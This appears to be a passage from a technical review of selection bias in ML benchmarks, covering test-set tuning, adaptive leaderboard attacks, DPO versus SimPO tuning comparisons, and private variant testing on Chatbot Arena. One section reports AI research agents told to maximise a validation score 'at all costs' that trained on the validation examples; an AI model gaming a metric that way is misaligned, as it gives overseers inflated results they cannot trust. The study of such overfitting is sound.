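The bias generally shrinks as the test set grows. MRPC and MNIST-1D have nearly as many test examples as AlpacaEval has prompts, and RTE has about as many as Arena-Hard. For 30 candidates and 750 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.9 points, while the average bias on MRPC was 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, both rules picked the same configuration in almost half of the runs, so there was no gap in those runs.

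On CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000-image replication by Recht and others, the advantage of tuning on the test set disappeared. Configurations tuned on the test set averaged 86.12% accuracy and those tuned on validation data 86.16%, while tuning on CIFAR-10.1 itself gave 86.55%. Tuning on either set of images favored configurations that did well on it by luck, and that luck did not carry over to the other set.

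Tuning every model on the test set barely changed the rankings averaged over 30 runs. The order of the eight models was the same as under validation tuning on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one neighbouring pair swapped places. Those pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. But published comparisons usually use far fewer than 30 runs, and within a single run, test tuning reversed an average of 1 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs, depending on the task. Tuning only one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data distorted the rankings much more, moving that model up in 18 of the 40 cases.

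Fregonara and colleagues call the effect small relative to other noise, because in 35 of 40 cases it was below the standard deviation between runs. That comparison is a little too reassuring, because differences between runs push scores both up and down and average out over many papers, while selection bias always pushes them up. The experiment also used random search, in which earlier results never influence later candidates. The researchers say manual tuning or a search algorithm that learns from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

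### Feedback on several tasks at once

One popular explanation for the mild results is that researchers react only to clear new records. An analyst who hears about a router only when it beats the previous best learns about very few of the above-average routers, and so has little to combine. In 2015, Blum and Hardt turned this idea into a leaderboard mechanism called the Ladder and showed that it needs a test set about as large as a non-adaptive comparison needs.

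Allouah and Duchi point out that the explanation weakens when a benchmark has several scores. Suppose three models are tested in turn on two tasks. The first scores 90% and 10%, the second 60% and 60%, and the third 10% and 90%. On the average of the two tasks, only the second model sets a new record. If users can choose how to weight the tasks, the third model also becomes the best for those who care only about the second task. With more tasks, many more models can be the best under some weighting, and each of them reveals a little about the test data.

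Their theorem concerns a leaderboard that receives $k$ models one after another and must report the best score so far under any weighting of $d$ criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows as $\log k$. Once $d$ is at least a constant times $\log k$, the size grows as $\sqrt{k}$, which is as bad as the rate for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. The result holds even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no scores.

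Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with random routers like those above. They chose two models with complementary strengths on a separate set of questions. They submitted up to 32,768 routers between these two (2,048 for LiveBench) and combined the promising ones into a final router by majority vote. One attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The other saw a router's results on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on one. They repeated each attack 250 times with new splits between reused and held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

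| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused questions | Score gap, task results / overall records | False winners, task results / overall records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |

The score gap, in points, is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the leaderboard's best published score and the best score on held-out questions. No final router ranked first on held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker with task results learned about 1,018 routers on average, and the attacker with overall records learned about two.

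This shows that the benchmarks are vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about a team tuning DPO, because nobody tunes a learning rate by submitting thousands of random mixtures. The theorem describes growth over many submissions, and for 48 candidates the difference between $\ln k$ (3.9) and $\sqrt{k}$ (6.9) is smaller than the unknown constants. The theorem is relevant in practice because preference-training teams do watch many scores. Mahadik and colleagues scored each model on eleven tests, and a team that did the same could use all eleven to plan its next round. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem.

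### Short recipes

Bertran and colleagues offer a different explanation for the mild results. Even a long search usually produces a recipe that fits in a line or two, and a recipe that short can contain little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

They tested this with AI research agents built on Claude Opus. An explorer agent trained models repeatedly and saw their scores on a validation set. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent compressed its strategy into a prompt of 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received that prompt and the training data but no validation data, code or logs. The eight tasks ranged from census data to language modelling, and one was training a reward model on Anthropic's preference dialogues.

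With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% (relative) of the explorer's validation result at 38 of 41 points, including all four for the reward model. In the six tasks where the team tried an empty prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did carry useful information.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. It still matched or slightly outperformed an explorer that saw full scores on all eight tasks. This restriction makes it possible to count outcomes. With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at the seventh improvement. The 95% margin at that point is 4.7 points for 5,000 test examples, and the same formula gives 11.7 points for 805 prompts. On the five classification tasks, the observed validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0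 to 1.9 points.

To try to disprove this explanation, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. The explorers trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 points their validation result was more than 10% better than their holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts could not match the explorers' results at any of these 38 points. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce is a good but imperfect sign of overfitting.

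The evidence for short recipes is stronger than their mathematical guarantee. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin for 805 examples is 47 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since most strings of tokens are not recipes. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, not to the explorer's. The reproducer also has knowledge of its own. Claude may have learned from its training data which settings work on CIFAR-10, and earlier researchers may have found those settings by tuning on the same test images. A short recipe would then reflect much more feedback from the test set than its token count suggests.

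This applies well to a DPO search, whose result is typically a learning rate, a value of β, a number of steps and perhaps a decoding temperature. Together these take at most a few dozen tokens to write down. If a team releases the winning model, the choice of random seed and checkpoint adds only a few more bits.

### From answer keys to judges

The sampling arithmetic applies directly to raw win rates, because they are averages of verdicts between 0 and 1. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so the bounds apply to it only approximately. Based on results from test sets of similar size, a single random search over about thirty configurations probably inflates a score on 805 prompts by one or two points. Several rounds of tuning by hand could inflate it more, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

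The reassuring results from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 carry over less well to AlpacaEval. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images and AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling errors on AlpacaEval are about 3.5 times as large at the same success rate. Rankings are also less stable when models score close together. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst models on each task were between 3 and 15 points apart, and the pairs that changed places were nearly tied. Published DPO variants are often much closer together than those best and worst models.

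The biggest difference is that a language-model judge applies the same preferences to every prompt. If it favors long answers, a search can find settings that produce them, and the higher win rate will also appear on new prompts. CIFAR-10 is scored against an answer key, which has no general preferences to exploit, so a false gain there comes from lucky guesses on particular test images and doesn't carry over to new ones.

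Keeping descriptions short does not prevent this. "Write longer answers" takes only a few tokens, and a fresh agent could follow it without seeing the benchmark. The result would count as a genuine improvement under the reproduction test, and also in a replication of AlpacaEval with 805 new prompts and the old judge. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 addresses one such preference, which researchers had already noticed, but it does not correct for a judge's other preferences unless they correlate with length.

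## Comparing offline methods under equal tuning

When a paper reports that its new offline method beats DPO, part of the lead may come from the new loss function and part from a better search for the new method's settings. SimPO is a good case for separating the two because Meng and colleagues published their search ranges, and other teams have since repeated the comparison with different ranges.

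### SimPO's loss and its lead over DPO

Let $s(y)$ be the model's log-probability for a response divided by the number of tokens in it. SimPO's loss on a pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \gamma\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the target margin.

Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −50, and the rejected one has 80 tokens and a log-probability of −48. The rejected response has the higher total, but the preferred one has the higher average per token, −0.5 against −0.6. Multiplying the difference by a β of 2 gives the preferred response a lead of 0.2. If the margin is 1, that lead is 0.8 short and the loss is 1.17. To reach the margin, the preferred response's average would have to be 0.5 higher than the rejected one's.

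The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for SimPO and three of the eight methods it was compared with. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO. SLiC-HF stops widening the gap between two responses once the gap reaches a threshold, and also trains the model to imitate the preferred response. The Base set-ups start from models fine-tuned on public data, and the Instruct set-ups from released chat models.

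| Set-up | DPO | R-DPO | SLiC-HF | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 | 26.9 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Configurations in the full grid | 12 | 48 | 64 | 48 | |

Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for every method. They also tried three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six margins for SimPO. If they ran every combination, they tested 12 configurations of DPO and 48 of SimPO. They report the best performance of each method and name no separate validation set for choosing the configuration. When they later applied SimPO to Google's Gemma 2, they relied "solely on automated metrics" during development. They therefore probably chose the best configurations using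 the same benchmarks that appear in their results.

### Twelve configurations against forty-eight

If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of 48 configurations is 2.23 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 12 is 1.63 above it. SimPO's larger grid therefore gives it an expected advantage of 0.60 standard deviations even if the two losses are equally good.

The size of the lead in points depends on how much the scores vary. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) gives a measurement error of 0.83 points for the length-controlled win rate of a similar model. If all configurations were equally good and their scores differed only by this error, SimPO would lead by half a point. If their true win rates also had a standard deviation of 3 points, the lead would be 1.9 points, and most of it would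 be a real difference between the two selected models.

The number of configurations alone cannot explain the 6.4-point lead on Mistral-Base. For it to do so, the scores would need a standard deviation of more than 10 points. DPO's best score was 15.1%, so its average configuration would then have a win rate below zero.

The results for the other methods support this conclusion. R-DPO had as many configurations as SimPO, but it beat DPO by less than one point on average and scored below it on Llama-3-Base. SLiC-HF had the largest grid and scored below DPO in all four set-ups.

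The bell-curve calculation also treats the configurations as independent draws, which they are not. Meng and colleagues tried the same learning rates for both methods, so SimPO's extra configurations differ only in β and the margin. They also set the margin to zero to test what it contributes. That leaves at most eight configurations, fewer than DPO had, but SimPO still scored 16.8% on Mistral-Base, 1.7 points above DPO, and 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct, 4.1 points above DPO. So most of SimPO's full lead on Mistral-Base depends on searching for a margin, compared with less than half of its full lead on Mistral-Instruct.

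A good margin for SimPO was hard to find without judging newly generated responses. As the margin grew, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A developer who chose the margin by ranking accuracy would have made it too large.

### Where each method's range lies

A search can also be unfair if its range excludes a method's best settings. The lowest β that Meng and colleagues list for DPO is 0.01, although they noticed that smaller values could improve the AlpacaEval score on Mistral-Base. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched down to 0.001. Their best value for DPO was 0.005 on Mistral 7B and 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, both below the earlier range.

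SimPO uses a much larger β than DPO, 2.0 or 2.5, but divides it by the response length. For a response of 400 tokens, a β of 2 therefore multiplies the total log-probability by 0.005, which is the best β for DPO on Mistral. SimPO's search may have covered a useful training strength that DPO's search missed. This comparison is only arithmetic, and the two losses differ in other ways, but such a gap in DPO's search would explain why DPO did so much better in the later study.

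IPO's results changed even more. Meng and colleagues searched its β from 0.01 upwards, and IPO came sixth of nine methods on Mistral-Base with 11.8%. In the later study, the best β was 0.001, which raises the target gap from 50 to 500. IPO then came first of eight methods on the same base model with 24.5%. The wider range probably doesn't account for the whole change, because the teams fine-tuned their own starting models, used different decoding temperatures, and may have implemented IPO differently.

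### Eight methods on a common grid

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods under one procedure. They fine-tuned each base model on a public set of conversations, trained it on UltraFeedback, and tried at least six values of β with up to four learning rates. The experiments took 651 GPU-days in total. At three to six hours per run on eight GPUs, that is roughly 325 to 650 runs, which helps explain why few papers tune every competing method this thoroughly.

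Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, had no β and normally combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. Both score a response by its log-odds,

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's probability for the response, averaged per token on the log scale. The researchers separated the two stages and multiplied the log-odds by β.

In a first experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with β still fixed at 1, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%, and raised ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. In the main experiment, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

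The largest gain from tuning β came on summarising forum posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, where the win rate rose by 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. After tuning, ASFT won 87.2% of comparisons, so with β at 1 it had won only about 44%, even with its best learning rate. The other seven methods ended between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 prompts, chance could explain their order. ASFT's best β, 0.001, was one of the smaller values the team had added to the standard grid for this task.

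The grid varied by method. On the Llama models, the researchers skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because results had worsened as the rate fell. For SimPO on the 8B model, they used a single learning rate and the ratio of margin to β that Meng and colleagues had recommended. That left only seven new configurations for SimPO there, but its settings already reflected Meng and colleagues' search. The table shows the results on UltraFeedback, and its AlpacaEval columns give length-controlled win rates.

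| Method | Loss type | Full grid, 8B | Best AlpacaEval, 3B | Best AlpacaEval, 8B | Average of top three, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
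| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues write in their introduction that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". That fits the 3B results, where DPO has the highest score. But on the 8B model, the other three pairwise methods all scored above DPO on both benchmarks, by up to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. These differences are close to the measurement error, so "similar" is fair.

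ORPO's first place on the 8B model also depends on a single configuration. Its best run scored 28.25%, but its top three runs averaged 25.67%, the lowest such average among the four pairwise methods. A paper that reported only the best scores would rank ORPO first, but a team with time for only a few runs might do better with IPO.

SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on the 8B model and trailed it by 0.9 points on the 3B model. The Mistral 7B experiment is the closest repeat of the set-up that produced the 6.4-point lead. Every pairwise method there, including DPO, beat every pointwise one. The pointwise Cal-DPO scored 22.48% and SimPO scored 23.05%, so DPO was at most 0.6 points behind SimPO, even though SimPO's search covered up to 224 combinations and DPO's covered 24. SimPO did better on Arena-Hard, where its 22.3% was the highest score of any method and well above IPO's 15.9%.

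These results suggest that most of SimPO's original AlpacaEval lead on Mistral-Base came from the settings and training set-up, and little from any advantage of its loss over well-tuned DPO. The repeat changed more than DPO's β range, so it doesn't isolate how much β contributed to the change.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 to choose their best configurations, so their scores include some selection bias. Tuning grids of different sizes should distort the ranking only slightly, because measurement noise of 0.83 points would raise the best score from 36 configurations by about 0.6 points more than the best score from 7.

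### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest difference in the 8B results is between the two types of loss. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss has one term for the preferred response and a separate term for the rejected one. With β included, ORPO and ASFT are a good illustration, because both use log-odds:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta r(y_w) - \beta r(y_l)\big),$$

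$$L_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta r(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta r(y_l)\big).$$

The four pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more than the four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval's length-controlled score and 4.9 more on Arena-Hard. A larger search cannot explain the gap, because the pairwise methods had 7 to 24 configurations each and the pointwise ones had 24 to 36.

To test whether the grouping could be a coincidence, the researchers compared it with the other 69 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. On the 8B model, the pairwise group had the largest possible lead on four measures: AlpacaEval's length-controlled and raw win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench, an 80-question test that they scored with the Kimi K2.5 model. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this on any one measure would be 1 in 70, or 0.014, the lowest p-value the test can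 produce.

The results on the 3B model were mixed. The p-value was again 0.014 for both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but it was 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate, where the lead was only half a point, and 0.443 for MT-Bench.

The four measures come from the same eight models, so they are not four independent confirmations. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't report choosing the grouping before they saw the scores. If they noticed it afterwards, the evidence is weaker than 0.014 suggests.

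Their mathematics experiments are a better check, because the researchers used answer keys instead of a judge and averaged the results over four random seeds. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the four pairwise methods averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% across six tests, while the pointwise methods all scored about 31%. The team also tried the scoring formula from another method, AlphaPO, in both types of loss. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version scored 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. This comparison best isolates the effect of the loss type, though the difference at 7 billion parameters was only 0.2 points.

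Pointwise losses may do worse because they make the model adjust scores that are already in the right order. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3, the rejected one has a score of 1, and β is 1. The pairwise loss is 0.13. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves it at 0.13, but lowers the loss for ASFT, a pointwise method, from 1.36 to 0.63. ASFT therefore trains the model to lower both scores, even though their order was already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model needs for harder pairs. In simulations with very small networks, pointwise losses did worse only when the data gave some prompts higher scores overall and the network was neither too small nor too large. That matches the pattern across their language models, but does not show that the same mechanism caused it.

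### A method built from parts that scored well

A search can also cover the parts of the loss. *RainbowPO* begins with seven components found in earlier methods, such as length normalization, a margin and a supervised fine-tuning term. The team added them to DPO, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the result, and kept or dropped each one largely based on the model's AlpacaEval 2 score. In this greedy search, the team tuned only the most important setting after adding each component.

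The final method scored 51.7%, compared with 41.9% for the DPO model it started from. Length normalization added 2.4 points, a new kind of reference model added 3.2, a change to the learning-rate warm-up added 1.1, and weighting each prompt added 3.1. The warm-up change is not part of the loss, so DPO might have benefited from it too.

The new reference model shows why such a method is hard to compare with its predecessors. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities under the model in training, and let $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same difference under the original reference model. The loss is then

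$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta - \alpha\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma\big).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives DPO with length normalization. If the search includes both values, its winner cannot score below either method on the benchmark used to choose $\alpha$. If a team tries five evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and all are equally good, one of the three middle values will score highest by chance 60% of the time, and the team would then conclude that mixing the methods works better than using either one.

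The gain of 3.2 points is larger than chance would usually produce, but it depended on the judge. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the same change raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.5 points and lowered the raw win rate by 0.9. Removing the mixture from the finished method lowered its score by 1.1 points under GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 0.7 under Llama. The team used the second judge to check for bias in the first, and this check gives little support for the mixture.

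*RainbowPO* also shows how much SimPO's lead depends on the training schedule. The next table gives length-controlled win rates after one epoch (one pass through the data) and after three. For the three-epoch runs, the team also adjusted both methods' settings further.

| Training | Judge | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | GPT-4 Turbo | 37.95 | 47.96 | 10.0 |
| Three epochs | GPT-4 Turbo | 43.65 | 48.40 | 4.8 |
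| One epoch | Llama-3-70B | 55.46 | 61.94 | 6.5 |
| Three epochs | Llama-3-70B | 60.13 | 60.90 | 0.8 |

SimPO hardly changed, while DPO improved by about five points under both judges. Meng and colleagues had trained every method for one epoch because preliminary tests suggested that this generally worked best. On this model, that shared setting favoured SimPO. The new method and SimPO were also almost level after one epoch, at 48.1% and 48.0% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and SimPO was slightly ahead with Llama as the judge.

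### A component with a consistent effect

Some differences between losses persist across teams and tuning searches. The supervised fine-tuning term, which trains the model to imitate preferred responses, lowered AlpacaEval scores in three studies. In a later experiment by Meng and colleagues, adding it to SimPO reduced the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. In *RainbowPO*, adding it to length-normalized DPO lowered the score by 4.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO scored 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it when both versions started from a fine-tuned model.

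This may explain why SLiC-HF did badly despite its large grid. Its loss includes the term, and the search never set the term's weight to zero. In the original comparison, the other methods with this term (RRHF, CPO and ORPO) also scored below DPO in all four set-ups.

The same term can be useful for other purposes. In the SimPO experiment, it raised accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1%. The learning rate involves a similar trade-off. A SimPO model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.0% on a version of GSM8K. Doubling the rate raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 53.7% but lowered the GSM8K score to 57.4%. Meng and colleagues released the model trained at the higher rate, and reported the trade-off after users complained about its weaker results on other tests. A search that selected models by GSM8K score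 would have chosen the lower rate, and might have ranked the losses differently.

### Baselines copied from earlier papers

An unequal comparison can persist because later papers reuse its scores. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose running DPO only on the easier pairs in a dataset. They train models on half of the data, measure the loss on the other half, and discard the pairs with the highest loss. They suggest using AlpacaEval 2 to decide how many pairs to keep. For UltraFeedback they kept half, based on experiments with AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and a reward model as judge.

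Their method scored 27.1% on Mistral, 12 points above DPO. But for consistency, they reused the DPO score of 15.1% from the SimPO paper, along with the scores of several other methods. They also copied an apparent labelling error. For Llama-3-Base, the SimPO paper's main table lists a length-controlled win rate of 12.3% and a raw win rate of 13.7% for SLiC-HF, while its appendix lists the same two numbers for CPO.

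DPO scored above 22.48% on Mistral when Gorbatovski and colleagues searched smaller values of β, so much of the 12-point lead could disappear against a better-tuned baseline. The new method might also improve, because Gao and colleagues fixed β at 0.01 in the experiments that established their approach. Testing whether the lead holds would require training both versions from the same starting model with the same range of β.

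## Repeated submission to public leaderboards

Teams that copy a baseline from an earlier paper also benefit from the search that produced it. Public leaderboards spread this kind of feedback faster because anyone can submit a model, read its score, change the training recipe and submit again.

### One round of the loop

Chatbot Arena, whose operators have called themselves LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena, lets developers test models before release. A team that trains with DPO could use it like this:

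1. The team trains several variants, and the operators add each one under an anonymous label.
2. Users type prompts, compare each variant's response with another model's, and vote. New human preferences enter at this step.
3. The operators compute a rating for each variant and send it privately to the team, along with some of the conversations.
4. The team keeps the variant with the highest rating or changes its recipe, so the votes become selection feedback.
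5. If the team also trains on the votes, they become training feedback as well.
6. The team submits its next variants, and new users vote on them.

On AlpacaEval, a language model judges the responses in the second step, so the new preferences come from an AI. The 805 prompts stay the same, so a model that was lucky on them once will probably be lucky again, and later changes to the recipe can build on that luck. Chatbot Arena's users bring mostly new prompts and cast new votes, so luck in one round does not help in the next. On both leaderboards, though, a style the judges prefer will keep earning wins.

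### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates how much developers used private testing. From January to March 2025, its researchers, several of them at the AI company Cohere, collected 5,864 Chatbot Arena battles and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's tests came shortly before it released Llama 4. Models sometimes answer such questions wrongly, so these counts are approximate. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

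Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. On its scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The fit assumes that the votes for each model are a representative sample. If a developer tests $N$ variants and publishes only the one with the highest rating, that assumption fails, because a variant with an unlucky set of votes never appears. Writing $\hat\beta_k$ for the measured rating of variant $k$, and assuming that the variants come from the same distribution, the researchers show that

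$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

This inequality holds whether the ratings differ by luck or because some variants are better. It therefore shows that testing more variants raises the published rating, but not how much of the increase is selection bias.

The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper gives two different figures for its size. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from twenty.

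They then tried it on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were identical. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. They also submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had done well on different internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

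### How much of the gain is luck

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the benefit of pre-release testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck in the votes with real differences between variants. LMArena sees no problem with gains from real differences, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

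A rough calculation supports the operators' estimate of how much luck can raise a rating. Near an even match, one rating point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, and $n$ votes measure a win rate with a standard error of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. The standard error of a rating is therefore about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. On average, the best of ten identical variants would be rated 10 points too high and the best of 50 would be rated 14 points too high, close to the operators' figure of 11. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of ten only if each variant had fewer than 30 votes.

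With thousands of votes, most of a 50- or 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The winner's measured rating would be about 32 points above the average, of which 29 would be real improvement and 3 would be luck.

The operators also complained that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve without fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The paper now describes simulated battles and fitted ratings, so the researchers may have revised it.

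The operators call the boost minimal, which is fair for win rates but less so for ranks. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. But *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That corresponds to a 56-point lead, or about 3 points per place, so gaining 11 points by luck could move a model up three or four places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first.

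The operators' other argument is that selection bias disappears as new users vote. The speed depends on whether the rating still includes the private votes. If it combines 3,000 private votes with 3,000 new ones, half the bias remains. If it uses only votes cast after the developer chose the variant, no bias remains, which is why Hays and colleagues say that private testing need not give developers an advantage from noise. But when the operators wrote their reply, they had been listing models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A new entry's rating could therefore be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose it.

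### What the rules allow

The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. The policy LMSYS (2024) published in March of that year described anonymous testing and let developers privately receive their results and up to 20% of the votes. Its steps for unreleased models did not mention testing several variants, but a later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, added that all developers may do this. The researchers saw no private models from academic labs. LMArena replied that anyone could submit variants if LMArena had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year.

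The operators planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule they introduced in September 2025 covers every model tested anonymously before release. The model's score is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. The rule does not specify how many are enough, or whether the private votes stop counting afterwards. Arena can exclude old votes, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

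Arena's policy dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows multiple private variants without stating a limit, as does the version in use that October, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may withdraw an unreleased model, but they cannot stop the test of a public one, whose score Arena will publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every private score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time, but neither policy includes these measures.

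Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks consistent with the confidence intervals, so readers can tell that two copies a few places apart may be equally good.

Developers can also benefit from publicly submitting copies of a model, without any private testing. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues proved that an extra copy helps under much more general conditions, provided that the model has a realistic chance of winning and there are enough models and votes. In their simulation, which used Arena's January 2026 ratings as the true values, some models rose at least seven places with a single extra copy. Near-copies can also appear for ordinary reasons. For example, the Arena changelog lists Claude Opus 5 separately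 at two reasoning settings.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models, with no model allowed to score higher than one its developer ranked above it. In the Aya-Vision-8B experiment, ranking the 1069 copy first would leave both ratings unchanged, while ranking the 1052 copy first would lower the other copy's rating to 1052. A developer can't know which of two identical copies will do better, so its top score would average about 1060, no higher than with a single entry. The method removes the benefit of luck but still lets developers find variants that really are better. One weakness is that a developer might rank its open-weight model above a slightly stronger closed one to protect the open model's chances on a leaderboard for open models.

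### Choosing a variant or training on the data

Publishing the best of 27 variants conveys at most 4.8 bits about the votes. Training on the leaderboard's data is a stronger form of feedback, because each example can change the model directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, on 1,300 batches of 128 examples, varying only the share that came from Chatbot Arena battles.

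| Share from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as judge. The highest is more than double the lowest, but knowledge did not improve. LMArena fairly objected that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so this does not show that the model would gain as much with Chatbot Arena's users. The experiment also had no run using ordinary chat data from another source, so some of the gain may come from training on conversation in general.

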